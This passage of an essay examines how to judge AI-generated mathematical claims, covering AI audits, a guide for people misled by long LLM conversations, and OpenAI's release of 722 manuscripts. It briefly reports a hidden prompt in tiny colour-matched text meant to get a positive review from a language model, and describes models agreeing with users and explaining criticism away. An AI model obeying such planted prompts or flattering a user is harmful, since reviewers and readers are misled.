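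The tool's makers describe a similar case in which GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof. Three further reviews by OpenAI systems found nothing wrong with the repair, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it. In both cases a different way of reading helped, and that doesn't require a stronger model. AI systems can also provide a different reading for human reviewers. After experts had reviewed all their formal statements, Browning and colleagues ran three AI audits, using one company's model, then another's, then the first again, and found mistakes the experts had missed.

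An AI system's approval has other weaknesses. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, such models tend to confuse important errors in mathematics papers with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. Authors can also try to rig the result. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper containing a hidden prompt meant to get a positive review from a language model. Nick Brown, who had been looking for such prompts, found one in a preprint's figure, written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph.

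An AI system's objection can be much more useful than its approval, because an objection may come with something a reader can check. If the system gives a counterexample with small numbers, anyone who can do the arithmetic can confirm it, even if they don't trust the system.

### A guide for people who think they have made a breakthrough

The author of a mistaken claim is sometimes the person most convinced by it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a guide by a LessWrong user called eggsyntax, is for people who have developed a theory in long conversations with a large language model (LLM) and now believe it is important. The guide recommends three steps and lists warning signs, which include having no earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, combining several fields, and using words like "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence".

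1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has no memory of the earlier conversations. Ask whether the project is valid and novel and whether the mathematics is right, without revealing that it is your own. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take criticism back to the first model, which may explain it away.
2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis that could be false. Publish a prediction, then run an experiment that would expose the mistake if there is one.
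3. Write the shortest and simplest version you can, link to the evaluation and the data, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The first step removes one source of error, a model's tendency to agree with the person it has been talking to. It can't remove errors that all such models miss, so a favourable answer is weaker evidence than a critical one.

The second step attracted the most criticism. One commenter objected that much good science, such as building instruments or explaining existing data, involves no experiment, and that the guide would make its intended readers feel excluded. The commenter preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to others. eggsyntax mostly agreed. But people who have been fooled would probably decide that their own theory was an exception, so telling them that experiments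 are sometimes unnecessary might do more harm than good.

Another commenter thought the guide mixed up whether a claim is valid with how to get a community to pay attention to it. To get attention, the commenter advised contacting researchers early and asking them what to do next. A third doubted that anyone skilled enough to do novel research with a language model could be fooled this way. eggsyntax replied that this was too strong, and cited studies in which judges who didn't know the source rated models' research ideas at least as highly as people's.

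The guide doesn't fit exploratory formalisations well. In a footnote, eggsyntax says that the second step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, but claims no qualification to suggest a replacement. For a formal claim about rationality or agency, a reasonable substitute would be to write down, before calculating, what the definition should imply in a few simple cases, and then check whether it does.

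### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced most of the manuscripts, and almost nobody could check more than a few of them.

Some came with machine-checked proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) quotes the repository's own estimate that roughly 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, the proof assistant that also checked Lorell's theorem. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a partial catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, marks which families have Lean versions. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major conjecture about problems that are hard to solve even approximately.

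*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 of the families, labels 19 as having a formalised main result. One is the claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. According to the survey, the labels don't mean that anyone had compiled the code or traced everything the proofs depend on. For two of the 19, the inspected code covered only part of the family's claims.

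OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Jaffe and Quinn wanted clear labels of this kind. In August, by contrast, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

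OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg attributes the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article appeared at the end of November and still reported three withdrawals.

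Three out of 722 is a poor estimate of how many contain serious errors, because the count depends on how many people have read them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

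Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough. Knowing how the model behaved when it failed would help readers estimate the starting share *π*. If it often wrote convincing proofs of false statements, a convincing proof among the 722 would be weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

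A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. Bastounis and colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One of them, Anders Hansen, still thinks the code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. For a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, such a mismatch matters much less than an error in how the code states the theorem.

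Later that October, OpenAI announced more results and asked well-known experts to examine some of them. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logical problems. The group examining it includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group stressed in an open letter that its involvement didn't certify the result. An independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies the day before not to choose in advance who receives their results, partly because doing so lets the companies benefit from those people's reputations.

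Another of these announcements concerned the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five decided what to do with it, and the committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. One member is Arthur Jaffe, who argued alongside Quinn in 1993 that journals should announce results only once they had accepted the full paper. So when a company names eminent people, a reader should find out whether they have finished checking the proof or only agreed to look at it.

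### Proofs that nobody can explain

Tao is less worried about wrong proofs than about correct ones that nobody understands. He argues that for most of history, people who solved a hard problem usually also advanced the other goals of mathematics by developing a new technique, training students and improving the theory. Mathematicians could therefore measure progress by counting solved problems. But a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it directly (Goodhart's law), and AI companies have strong incentives to aim at this one.

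Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. AI systems speed up the first two far more than the last two. If AI systems keep improving, he expects proofs to pile up between the stages. Dozens of AI-generated proofs have already appeared on Bloom's website of Erdős problems. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters have said they aren't qualified to.

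Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

This rule is useful to outsiders because they can find out whether anyone has given such a talk and how experts responded. But it is too strict as a test of truth. Lorell hadn't gone through the details of his Lean proof about natural latents, yet there was little reason to doubt the theorem once a reader had connected it to his own formal statement. Tao's rule is better as a test of whether a result is ready for other mathematicians to build on. It also works well for informal proofs, because an author who can't explain a step may not have noticed that it fails.

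### What strict filters throw away

Filters can also reject sound proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes another expert who found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the article, asked ChatGPT about the high-profile results, and it called at least one of them a serious hallucination. If Sutherland is right that most of the results are correct or fixable, anyone acting on judgements like these would have discarded a lot of sound mathematics.

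The illustrative calculation left out this problem by assuming that readers never reject a right claim. If each of two independent readers also rejects 20% of the right claims, 18 of the 50 right claims are lost, and a claim accepted by both readers is right with probability 27% rather than 37%. A reader who rejected every claim would be correct 95% of the time but would learn nothing from the right ones.

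This harms outsiders most. If an established researcher's paper looks strange, people will usually reread it, but they may never read a paper by an unknown author who used a language model to write in a second language. eggsyntax insists that a model's involvement isn't a reason to dismiss an idea, although LessWrong's moderators reject posts that rely heavily on language models. The moderators' policy is understandable, since they have limited time and receive many bad theories. Tao supports automatic filters for the same reason, but wants humans to keep making the final decision. It seems fairest to decide what to read first by signs that are quick to check, and to call a claim wrong only when someone has found an error in it.

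Machine-checked proofs could help outsiders more than anyone, because their correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them. An unknown author can take a statement that an expert has already formalised and submit a proof of it, and the expert needn't read the proof to know that it is valid. Someone who proposes a new definition still needs a person to read it, and their best chance of finding a reader is probably a one-page statement with a small worked example in which the new definition gives a better answer than the old one.
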